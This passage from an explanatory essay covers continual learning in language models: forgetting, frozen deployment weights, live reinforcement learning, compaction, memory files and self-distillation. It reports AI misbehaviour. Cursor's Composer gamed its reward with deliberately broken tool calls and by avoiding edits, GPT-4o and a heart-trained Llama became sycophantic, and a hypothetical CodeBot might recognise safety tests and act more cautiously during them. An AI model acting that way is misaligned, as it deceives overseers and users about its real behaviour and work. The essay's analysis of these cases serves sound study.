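where L_replay measures how far the model's predictions on the replayed text have moved from those of the original model. This is distillation, as in Learning without Forgetting, but on text that resembles the old data instead of the new. It almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

The form of the replay loss made a big difference. Marek and colleagues also tried replaying text from another developer's pretraining collection, which worked just as well when they penalised changes in the model's predictions. But when they trained the model to predict that text, the model forgot more than with no replay at all, perhaps because the text was one more new thing to learn. This may help explain why Thede and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding general instruction data, which may not resemble the model's original training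 data.

Replay also makes training faster. Large steps normally cause more forgetting, and small steps take longer to reach the same result. With replay, Marek and colleagues could take large steps with little forgetting.

These shares weaken the old objection that retraining takes too much computing. In the previous section's example, retraining on everything after each of 100 tasks takes 5,050 units of computing. If old data make up only 5% of each round, the total falls to about 105 units, and at 25% it is about 133. This assumes that the same small share would still protect a hundred earlier tasks. Most of Marek's experiments added only one new task, and the paper warns that a longer sequence could bring other problems, such as loss of plasticity.

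## Why deployed models keep their weights frozen

If a small share of old text is usually enough to prevent forgetting, developers could in principle keep training a language model after its release. Nearly all of them freeze the weights instead, mostly for reasons that have little to do with forgetting.

### The release cycle

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the life of a current language model as four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. While people use the model, the developer may collect their feedback, train a new version on it, test that version and swap it in.

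OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a deployed model. In the year after it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT. For each update, it often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one candidate. The candidate went through automated tests, safety tests and hands-on trials by experts. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

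A developer's line of models therefore learns over months, although no deployed copy does. Suppose the freight company's customs clerks keep correcting the same mistake by the model throughout February. If the freight company lets the developer use those corrections, they may help train a version released to every customer at once in the summer.

The new version doesn't have to inherit the old one's weights. Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, built its coding models Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It improved the newer version with harder tasks and new training methods. A developer who returns to a common starting point avoids accumulating forgetting from one version to the next. Everything outside the weights can still carry over. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data for that model included trillions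 of tokens from Cursor, among them records of programmers working with agents. Large groups of agents also built practice environments for it, some of which would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

### One copy for all users

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that model has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active at a time. At one byte per weight, a single copy takes up about a terabyte. Private copies for a million users would take up about a million terabytes, and most would sit idle most of the day. Sharing one copy also saves work, because a server can process many people's requests together and read each weight from memory once for the whole group.

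Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes private versions much smaller. It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it has about 67 million entries. At rank 16, B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192, so training adjusts only 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, 1/256 as many. If the same ratio held for every matrix in a terabyte-sized model, a private adapter would take about 4 gigabytes. The server can still compute Wx for all users together and then add each user's correction, B(Ax).

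The low rank also limits what an adapter can do. For any input x, the correction is a combination of B's 16 columns, so it can move that layer's output in only 16 independent directions out of 8,192. That may be enough for a house style or an unfamiliar form. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, and doubts that any number of them would turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. Google nevertheless offers LoRA to businesses that want to adapt its Gemini models.

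Serving costs explain why nobody gets a private copy of a trillion-weight model, but not why developers leave the shared copy unchanged, since sending out new weights is fairly easy. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks describes moving Composer's weights between data centres during training. A training step takes 5 to 15 minutes and changes relatively little, so the difference between two versions can be about a twentieth of the full terabyte. Sending it across the world usually takes under a minute, and the receiving server pauses for perhaps 30 seconds to load it.

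Training a deployed model on everything it handles would be expensive. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, puts the computing needed to train on a piece of text at about three times what it takes to run the model on it once, because the program also has to work out two sets of gradients. A developer who served the model and also trained it once on all that text would therefore need roughly four times the computing of serving alone. Some customers would surely pay for this if the training reliably made the model better at their work.

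### Weak feedback

Training a deployed model on its conversations often wouldn't improve it, because most conversations don't show whether the model's answers were right. If an AI freight assistant enters the wrong tariff code, a clerk may fix it or the customs office may object three months later, but neither event appears in the conversation.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's AI chatbot mark about 0.1% of its messages with a heart. At that rate, someone who receives 50 replies a day would leave one heart roughly every three weeks. The hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left them as a way of saying goodbye. A heart shows that the user was pleased, which is only loosely related to whether the reply was correct.

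Han and colleagues trained a model to predict whether users would react to a reply with a heart, and used its predictions as part of the reward for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each. Giving the predictions a small weight in the reward produced 9.7% more hearts than giving them none, and a larger weight produced 28% more. However, helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further at the larger weight. The predictor sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since people rarely send a heart after being refused. Replies also kept ending with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" when the reward put too much weight on hearts.

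OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes, including this one, had together weakened the main reward signal that limited such behaviour. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

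Real use also gives only one attempt at each task. In simulated training, Dzhulgakov explains, the program might run 16 or 128 attempts at the same task and compare them to find which behaviour worked better. When a user reports success on a single attempt, the model may have done something clever or the task may have been easy. A large product can partly overcome this by averaging many users' reactions. With n independent reactions, the random error in the average shrinks as 1/√n, so a hundred million reactions can reveal an improvement too small to detect with two hundred.

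Weak feedback is a strong reason not to train a private adapter on one office's daily work, and a weaker reason not to update a shared model. A clerk who types out a correction gives much better feedback than one who clicks a heart, but the assistant can save the correction in a note without any training.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

When a government safety institute tests a model with frozen weights, it tests the same model that people will use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that this stops being true if the weights keep changing, and gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. CodeBot might learn how to exploit software flaws from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might learn that people who object to a refusal are usually legitimate users, and so refuse less often. It might even learn to recognise safety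 tests and behave more cautiously during them. After six months, the original test report would no longer describe the model in use.

CodeBot is hypothetical, but in the experiment described in the previous section, ten training examples were enough to remove Llama-2-7B-Chat's resistance to harmful requests. The same weights hold a model's skills and its safety training, and ordinary training doesn't protect one from changes to the other. Repair is also harder, because nobody can reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights the way a developer can delete a harmful document from a database. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* adds that many alignment methods, which train models to behave as their developers intend, assume a single static base model.

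These are arguments against releasing untested updates. A developer could still update often if it froze and tested every version first, but the time good tests take would limit how often. For GPT-4o, the automated tests looked good and users in the A/B test liked the new version. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and the only warning came from expert testers who thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. A developer who released a new version every few hours would have to rely almost entirely on automated tests like the ones that missed this problem. This is probably the best reason to keep the shared copy of a general chatbot fixed for weeks or months, since people consult it about their health and could ask it for help with a weapon.

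A system's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen. OpenAI saw cases in which the memories ChatGPT had saved about a user made its sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests ways to make weight updates safer, such as automatically retesting a model once it has drifted a set distance from the version that passed its tests, or keeping safety behaviour in a separate part of the network that doesn't update. It acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

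### Poisoned and private data

Anyone who can influence the training data can also try to sabotage the model. The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours, users of the message board 4chan were encouraging one another to flood it with racist and antisemitic messages. Tay began posting similar messages, and Microsoft shut it down. Microsoft said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack" (Fortune, 2016). It did not elaborate.

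It is much less clear that Tay learned to be racist. Many of the offensive posts came from people who told it to "repeat after me", which requires no learning. According to one account in the AI Incident Database, the public doesn't know whether Microsoft built this function in or Tay somehow acquired it. According to another, the function was built in, but Tay also picked up some of the abusive language and used it unprompted. For instance, when somebody asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied with a remark about Hitler. This suggests that Tay did more than echo people, but it doesn't show that the weights had changed, because the words could have come from stored messages or the original training data. The incident is good evidence that strangers will attack a public chatbot, but we can't learn much from it about what happens when a model trains on their attacks.

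A shared copy also creates a privacy problem, because language models can memorise passages from their training data and reproduce them. If a developer trained the shared model on the freight company's customer list, a competitor might be able to extract some of it. A private adapter avoids this by keeping each customer's data separate.

Freezing the weights gives the developer time to filter attacks and private details out of conversations before training on them. It doesn't remove either danger, since the developer may still use the same conversations to train the next version. Poisoning and privacy therefore better explain why developers delay training on new data than why the delay should last for months.

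### Systems that do update their weights

Cursor has gone furthest, at least publicly, in shortening that delay. Its own posts describe two models that it updated several times a day. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (The Information, *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*), and by November the product was called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). The Chinese shopping site Taobao has made similar daily updates to a model that suggests searches on its homepage.

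| System | Time between updates | Feedback | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tab, Cursor's autocomplete (2025) | 1.5 to 2 hours | Whether users accept a suggestion | 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate |
| Composer 1.5, Cursor's coding agent (2026) | About 5 hours | Users' responses, including what happens to the agent's edits | Edits stay in the code 2.28% more often; 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups |
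| AIGQ, Taobao's search suggestions (2026) | One day | Clicks | More clicks in a ten-day test |

Tab predicts a programmer's next change to the code and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

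0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. To adjust the weights, the training program estimates the gradient of the average reward J:

∇J(θ) = E[R(c, a) ∇log π(a | c, θ)]

Here c is the user's code, a is the model's suggestion (or its choice to show nothing), R is the reward and π is the probability that the model picks a. The average has to run over choices made by the current model, so once the weights change, the formula no longer holds exactly for the old data. Cursor updated Tab so often because it had to put each new version in front of users to get fresh data.

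If both of Tab's reported changes are relative to the previous model, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and mainly benefited from seeing fewer unwanted ones. Other differences between the two models may have contributed to this improvement.

Composer does longer jobs, such as editing several files and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor updates it. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, and runs automated tests. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the new version.

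The model also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid the penalty by making a broken call when it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was making fewer and fewer edits. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done. That is true when a model stops editing code, but OpenAI found that users can be taken in quite easily by flattery.

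Live training has improved Composer, but only slightly, and Cassano calls it "pretty inefficient" because expensive processors sit idle until users respond. It also can't produce a good model from scratch, since people won't use a bad one long enough to provide feedback, so Cursor first teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation. Cassano expects the time between updates to grow again as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge the work only when it is finished.

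The AIGQ result is harder to assess. *AIGQ* (2026) attributes a 10.31% increase in orders to the whole system, but that figure came from a separate thirty-day test and doesn't isolate the effect of the daily updates.

All three systems follow the ordinary release cycle, just faster than usual. Cursor runs one fixed version of Composer for a few hours and then switches to another, and the model learns what suits its users on average. This does little for a team with unusual coding conventions, although Cursor was exploring versions for particular organisations.

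Cursor can also tolerate more forgetting than most developers. Cassano compares a model's weights to a storage drive with limited space, and he wants to use all of it for software engineering inside Cursor. If an update makes Composer worse at writing letters in German, few users will notice. A company that updated a general chatbot every five hours would need each update to include replay and tests covering everything its customers rely on.

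## Learning without changing the weights

The freight company can also improve its assistant by changing the model's input instead of its weights. There are four main ways to do this, and many products combine them.

| Method | What it keeps | Who or what decides | How the model gets it back | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every message, action and result | Nobody: the software appends everything | It has all of it in context at every step | The window fills up, and costs and errors rise before then |
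| Compaction | A summary of the older history | A model, once the history reaches a set length | The summary replaces the history it covers | The summary drops a detail or adds a mistake |
| Notes and skill files | Lessons, preferences, procedures | The agent, a second model or a person | The software loads them at the start, or the agent opens them when needed | An entry is wrong, out of date or never opened |
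| Retrieval | Documents, logs, past conversations | Usually the software, which saves everything | The agent or the software searches for relevant passages | The search misses the right passage |

### Keeping the full history

If the assistant reads and writes 40,000 tokens a day, a month of history comes to 1.2 million tokens and three years to about 44 million. Epoch AI, a research organisation, assumes about 100,000 tokens a day, or roughly 36 million a year, for a person who reads the equivalent of three papers and thinks at talking speed for six hours each day.

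Images take up far more room. Epoch AI assumes that an agent records its screen twice a second at 250 tokens per image. At that rate, a million tokens last about 33 minutes, and 10 billion tokens last eight months of continuous recording, or almost 700 working days for an agent that works eight hours a day. The estimate depends heavily on the recording rate. With one image every ten seconds, a million tokens would last 11 hours.

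In late 2026 the leading companies offer context windows of about a million tokens, slightly less than the assistant's month of text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million for Claude Fable 5.1, and LLM Reference's *Claude Fable Models by Anthropic* gives the same figure for Fable 5.2, which came out in November. According to AI Toolbox, Google's Gemini 4 models take 1,048,576 tokens, but free users of the Gemini app get only 32,000.

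Context windows have hardly grown recently. Epoch AI estimated that context lengths were growing 30-fold a year, but Gemini 2.5 Pro already had a window of a million tokens at the time. Google had also built a version of the older Gemini 1.5 Pro that could take 10 million tokens, but chose not to release it because it cost too much to run.

Much of that cost is memory. As a model generates text, it compares each new token with the earlier ones. To avoid repeating old calculations, the server saves two lists of numbers for every token in every layer, called a key and a value. The space needed is

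bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

A head is one of several parallel units in a layer that make these comparisons. With 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A million tokens take 328 GB. Users can share one copy of the weights, but each needs separate memory for their history.

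This example already saves memory through grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. If the model had 64 key-value heads instead of 8, a million tokens would take 2.6 terabytes. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes several current models with downloadable weights that save more memory. In Step 3.7 Flash, three out of four layers attend only to the last 512 tokens. In Qwen 3.6 27B, three out of four layers instead compress the past into a state of fixed size. If three-quarters of the example's layers attended only to the last 512 tokens, a million tokens would take about 82 GB, and storing each number in one byte would reduce that to 41 GB. *Gemma 4*, a technical primer on Google's open model, describes a similar mix of local and full-attention layers, along with sharing of stored keys and values. MiniMax M2.7,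 by contrast, uses full attention in every layer.

Long histories are also expensive to reread. Suppose a job takes 500 actions and each adds 2,000 tokens. The history ends at a million tokens, but over the whole job the model processes

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 500) ≈ 250 million tokens

This is the same kind of sum that made retraining after every task take so much computation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 if the server still has them saved from an earlier step. Rereading the history would cost about $50 if the server had all of it saved and $2,000 if it had none. OpenAI doubles its input rates for GPT-6 Astra when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens.

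A model may also use a long history badly. *Slipstream* (2026) describes "context rot", in which accuracy falls as the context grows, even when all the relevant information is there. The paper cites drops of 13.9% to 85%. Epoch AI mentions a simulated vending-machine business in which models sometimes behaved erratically and lost large sums well before their context windows were full. Newer models may do better. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens". The company's listed context windows stop at one million tokens, so the model presumably worked partly from summaries or notes.

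### Compaction

Compaction replaces older history with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* recommends it for long conversations and agent work, and the company's servers can do it automatically as the window fills. UK AISI's *Compaction* gives 90% of the window as the default trigger in the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute. The software can also warn the model beforehand to save anything important to its notes. *Slipstream* reports that many agents summarise well before the window is full, to avoid context rot. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a simpler method, which deletes the oldest tool results, such as the contents of files the model has already dealt with.

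Belcak and colleagues tested how much performance models lose when they summarise their context. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on six sets of long tasks, including software repairs and customer service, and made them summarise whenever the context reached a threshold between 6,000 and 36,000 tokens. Across 22 combinations of task and threshold, Opus scored between 3.7 percentage points worse and 5.6 better than with its full history, and GPT between 3.3 worse and 4.4 better. Each model lost more than two points in at most five combinations.

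They then made the models write a new summary after every action. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, Opus's score rose from 70.0% to 70.2% and GPT's fell from 84.4% to 82.4%. The shorter contexts were also cheaper to serve. For three open models, generating a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

But these tasks are short compared with a job. On the two software benchmarks, the typical full history reached 17,000 to 32,000 tokens, less than one day of the freight assistant's text. A month of that text would need about 33 summaries at a threshold of 36,000 tokens, and each would partly summarise the one before. If each summary kept 98% of the details that mattered later, and the agent had no other record, about half of those details would be left after a month (0.98³³ ≈ 0.51).

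Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, found a larger loss on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and web apps. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 84.1% of the tasks with its full history and 76.8% with summaries from OpenClaw, a widely used agent system. The share it solved on all three attempts fell from 78.6% to 64.3%. Discarding the oldest history instead was much worse, at 53.2%. The difference from Belcak's results may be partly due to the tasks. A programming agent that forgets what it changed can reread the code, but nothing in an app will correct an agent that has misread what the user wanted.

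Summaries can cause such misreadings. Min and Chen collected 29 sets of instructions that agent systems give their summarisers, and 21 of them call for decisions or next steps as well as a record of events. The summariser therefore has to work out what the agent should do next, and the agent later reads the summariser's guess alongside established facts. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the list of films, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

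In OpenClaw's summaries, 67.7% of the open to-dos had no source in the apps' output or the previous summary. Some of these may have come directly from the user's instructions, which Min and Chen didn't count as a source, so the figure doesn't show that two-thirds were wrong. The failed runs are better evidence. In 29 of the 35 they analysed, the fatal action carried out a particular entry in the summary. The apps' output supported only four of those entries and contradicted three.

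As a remedy, Min and Chen have a second model check each entry and delete any without a source. Across two benchmarks and two agent models, this raised the share of tasks solved on all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%. The check works only if the customer can read the summary. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that it doesn't intend people to interpret, so its customers can't run it. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that errors can't be detected from the summary alone, so even a readable summary may not reveal what is missing.

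Waiting until the context window is nearly full before summarising can make the summary worse. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), a model that has to compress 96,000 tokens at once attends poorly to the whole history and writes short, inconsistent summaries. Developers can also train models to summarise better by making the summary part of the task during reinforcement learning, as in *CompactionRL* (2026). The model then has to finish the task from its own summary and the last few exchanges. This training changes the weights before release, but they can stay frozen after deployment.

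### Notes and skill files

Unlike a summary, which helps the agent finish its current job, a note is meant for later jobs. The customs team might want the assistant to remember that a certain client always ships on Thursdays, or that the declaration program rejects commas. Longer procedures usually go into skill files. The software shows the agent a short description of each file, and the agent opens the full text when a task seems to need it, so a hundred procedures take up little of the context window.

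Either the agent or a person can write these files. In ACE, one of the methods in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a model marks the entries in a playbook as helpful, harmful or neutral after each series of tasks. A second step then adds new lessons under headings such as common mistakes and navigation tips. In that paper's experiment with web apps, the playbook could hold 50,000 tokens. At 500 tokens per working day, the freight assistant would fill one that size in 100 working days, or about five months.

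That version of ACE could add entries to its playbook but not remove them. If the carrier on the Rotterdam route changed, the playbook would contain both names, and the model would have to determine which was current. But an agent that can rewrite everything may delete information it will need again, as GEPA did when it moved from finance to biology.

Some skills may also be hard to put into words. Epoch AI raises the objection that a text summary loses too much of the tacit knowledge people gain by doing a task. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. Epoch AI thinks much longer contexts could help, since the agent could keep more of the original experience. It also mentions training the stored keys and values themselves so that they hold more than the same amount of text would.

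### Retrieval

With retrieval, the agent keeps the original records outside the context window and reads only the parts it needs. One common method turns each passage and each question into a list of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers best match the question's. An agent can also search files with the same commands a programmer would use.

Belcak and colleagues use coin tosses to show why an agent may need the original record. If an agent tosses a coin thousands of times, no summary of limited length can preserve every result, so an agent relying on one will eventually fail when asked about a particular toss. If the software saves each result in a file, the agent can look it up.

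They tested this kind of reading on seven sets of questions about long texts. The baseline put the whole text into the model's context, and the alternative let the model search the text in files. With files, the change in Opus 4.5's score ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 40, and GPT 5.6 Sol gained between 1 and 30.9 points. Some of the texts were longer than Opus's context window of 200,000 tokens, which put its baseline at a disadvantage, but GPT also improved with a window of about a million tokens. For most questions, the amount of text a model had to process when using files hardly grew with the length of the document.

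These tests give the model an explicit question, which signals that it should look something up. The earlier request for the cost of Friday's shipment contains no such signal, so the assistant would have to check the route, and then whether the carrier had changed, without being prompted. Retrieval also helps less when the lesson is spread over thousands of records and no single passage states it.

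### Which changes can stay outside the weights?

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared weight updates with text-based methods on four kinds of change: new subjects, changed facts, slow trends, and changes caused by an agent's own actions. The first three tests used Qwen3-8B and gave every method the same computing budget at each stage.

Of the eight methods, GEPA and ACE change only text. Four change the weights: ordinary fine-tuning, self-distillation, GRPO (reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question) and SDPO (training on pairs of the model's own better and worse answers). Cartridges freezes the main weights and trains a block of stored keys and values equivalent to 2,048 tokens. In-place test-time training adjusts some weights for each input, then resets them.

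| Change | Test | Text-based methods | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subjects | Tool use, then company finances, then biology | GEPA learned finance quickly, then lost nearly all of the gain | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting score in all three |
| Changed facts | Monthly snapshots of Wikipedia | GEPA reached 0.24 out of 1 on changed facts, but fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on unchanged ones | GRPO gained 1.6 points on average and kept unchanged facts more stable |
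| Slow trends | Share-price moves after annual reports, 2015 to 2020 | GEPA and ACE got worse at future years | Self-distillation reached about 62% on future years |
| The agent's own actions | Linked tasks in Gmail | An ACE playbook raised success on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5% | Fine-tuning raised a smaller model from zero to 40% |

Text-based methods did badly on new subjects partly because the test made GEPA and ACE carry one evolving prompt or playbook through all three subjects. A company could instead keep a separate skill file for each subject and load the right one, as it would with adapters, provided a person or a system recognised which subject had come up.

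The results on changed facts are much less clear than they first appear. The original test counted many trivial edits to Wikipedia, such as reformatted names and reordered lists, as changes in fact. An appendix to the paper describes a cleaned version that keeps only meaningful updates and gives partial credit. On that version, self-distillation no longer damaged the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, so the damage on the original test came mostly from the noisy data. But self-distillation still didn't learn the changed facts. The paper names only two methods that beat the untrained model on changed facts, SDPO and GRPO, which both reached about 0.22 in the last month, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

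The eight methods did not include retrieval, the obvious way to deal with a changed fact. An agent that could search the latest Wikipedia snapshot would not need to memorise the new facts. The paper concludes that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most of its settings and that those settings call for "actual learning". Rewriting a prompt may be insufficient, but because the experiment didn't include retrieval, it can't show that facts have to go into the weights.

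The Gmail tasks favour keeping experience in text. In a typical task, the agent creates a label, renames it and applies it to an email. The attempt fails if any step goes wrong. The ACE playbook helped a 32-billion-weight Qwen model at every task length, and raised its success rate on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. If the steps were equally hard and independent, success on each step would have risen from about 69% to 77% (the cube roots of those rates). Even at the higher rate, only about 8% of ten-step tasks would succeed, and in the experiment all the systems did come close to zero at that length.

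These results don't show whether the playbook was better than fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model was a quarter of the size and learned from larger models' successful examples, while the playbook drew on the agent's own attempts. The playbook also wasn't tested on held-out tasks, so some of its benefit may come from tasks it had already covered.

Slow trends are the best case for learning by gradient descent. No single annual report shows how companies' language relates to their share prices, and GEPA produced only generic advice about financial analysis. Self-distillation did better, but each year had only 50 test reports, and random guessing would score 62% or higher on a test that small about 6% of the time. Cartridges was the most consistent method, scoring 55% to 58% on both past and future years. It also learns by gradient descent, but it stores the result in a trained block of context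 and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

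## Methods that update a model's weights after release

Some lessons, such as the slow trends in annual reports, seem easier to learn by gradient descent than to write in a note. The usual way to put them into the weights is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers and often makes it forget what it learned before. Researchers have recently tried to reduce this forgetting by changing what the model trains on, which weights they update, and how often.

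### Training on the model's own answers

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The team trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion weights, on either mathematics, chemistry, or choosing the right software tool for a request. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce worked answers. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers and received a reward for each correct one. The team trained dozens of models with different settings so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. They then ran six public tests of general ability on the models.

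With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tests hardly changed as the model improved at the new subject. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new subject only with a loss of old abilities. In mathematics, even a small gain from this method came with a sharp drop on the old tests.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's behaviour on the new task had moved. Shenfeld and his co-authors measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

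KL(π₀ ‖ π) = E[log π₀(y | x) − log π(y | x)]

Here x is a question from the new task. The original model gives answer y with probability π₀, and the fine-tuned model gives it with probability π. The average runs over answers the original model would give. The result is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the original model's usual answers become less likely under the fine-tuned model. Computing it requires no data from old tasks, which helps because nobody has a full list of what a language model can do.

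The team checked this in a small network that first learned to classify pictures of digits and clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. In this second stage, the network only had to tell odd from even, so any even digit counted as a correct answer to a picture of an even digit. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever training method the team used. In the language models it explained 71%. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well. In the small network it explained at most 58% of the variation, even when the team weighted each change by its Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does.

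An example shows why reinforcement learning moves a model less. Suppose the freight assistant writes a certain customs entry in format A 45% of the time and in format B 5% of the time. Both are correct, and the other half of its attempts are wrong. Reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and scales up the rest, giving 90% A and 10% B. If the company instead fine-tunes the assistant on entries by a clerk who always uses B, it ends up at 100% B. Both versions are now always right, but the first is log 2 ≈ 0.69 from the original and the second is log 20 ≈ 3.0. (These figures use the divergence in the other direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), which stays finite when an answer disappears. It explained 93% of the forgetting in the small network.)

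Shenfeld and his co-authors prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the always-correct behaviour closest to the original. If the original model is right with probability p, that distance is −log p when nothing else restricts the model. A model that succeeds only once in a thousand attempts therefore has to move a distance of at least 6.9, and it has very few correct answers to learn from.

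Reinforcement learning has no special protection against forgetting beyond this. When the team trained the small network on supervised labels chosen to be correct and as close as possible to its existing behaviour, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. They also tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it learns from mistakes. A version that used only the correct answers still forgot little, while SimPO, which trains on pairs of good and bad answers from other sources, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The SimPO result conflicts somewhat with the finding by Thede and colleagues that training on pairs caused far less forgetting than imitation. SimPO has no term that keeps the model near its original behaviour, which might explain the difference.

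Increasing model size did not prevent forgetting during supervised fine-tuning. On the chemistry task, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights all lost old abilities when trained to a high score, although the larger ones had more ability to begin with. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a large shift on a new task damages old skills, or whether the relationship holds in the largest commercial models.

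### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a freight company is more likely to have a folder of finished declarations than a program that can grade new ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to train on a model's own answers using only such demonstrations. The same model plays two roles:

1. As the student, it reads a question and writes an answer.
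2. As the teacher, it reads the question together with an expert's demonstration, and works out how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In theory, training should reduce KL(π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c)), where c is the demonstration. In practice, the team got better results with the two distributions swapped. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. A frozen teacher fell behind as the student improved, and a teacher identical to the current student made training unstable.

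The method depends on the teacher being both good and close to the original model. Qwen2.5-7B chose the right tool call for 42% of requests without a demonstration in its context, and for all of them with one. With the demonstration, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations.

The table gives each model's score on the new subject, with its average on six older tests in brackets. "Repair" means extra training to bring the fine-tuned model back towards its original behaviour on general prompts.

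| Training | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 (65.5) | 42.9 (65.5) | 30.1 (65.5) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 (53.4) | 63.2 (56.0) | 35.5 (60.2) |
| Fine-tuning, then repair | 66.0 (60.2) | 63.1 (63.7) | 35.6 (62.6) |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 (64.5) | 70.6 (65.4) | 40.2 (65.4) |

Models trained with self-distillation learned more and forgot less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning in all three subjects, although the averages hide some losses on individual tests. On a test of following precise instructions, the original model scored 74.3. After chemistry training, it scored 35.3 with supervised fine-tuning and 66.8 with self-distillation. When the team taught one model all three subjects in turn, it kept its earlier skills with self-distillation, but with supervised fine-tuning it lost each one as soon as training on the next began.

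The team also taught the model about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after its pretraining. Self-distillation got every detail right on 89% of questions, compared with 80% for supervised fine-tuning and 91% for a model with the right article in its context. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, self-distillation scored 98% and fine-tuning 80%. Self-distillation did much worse on changed facts in the July 2026 comparison on Qwen3-8B. A new earthquake doesn't contradict anything the model has already learned, which may make it easier to learn than a replacement for an old fact.

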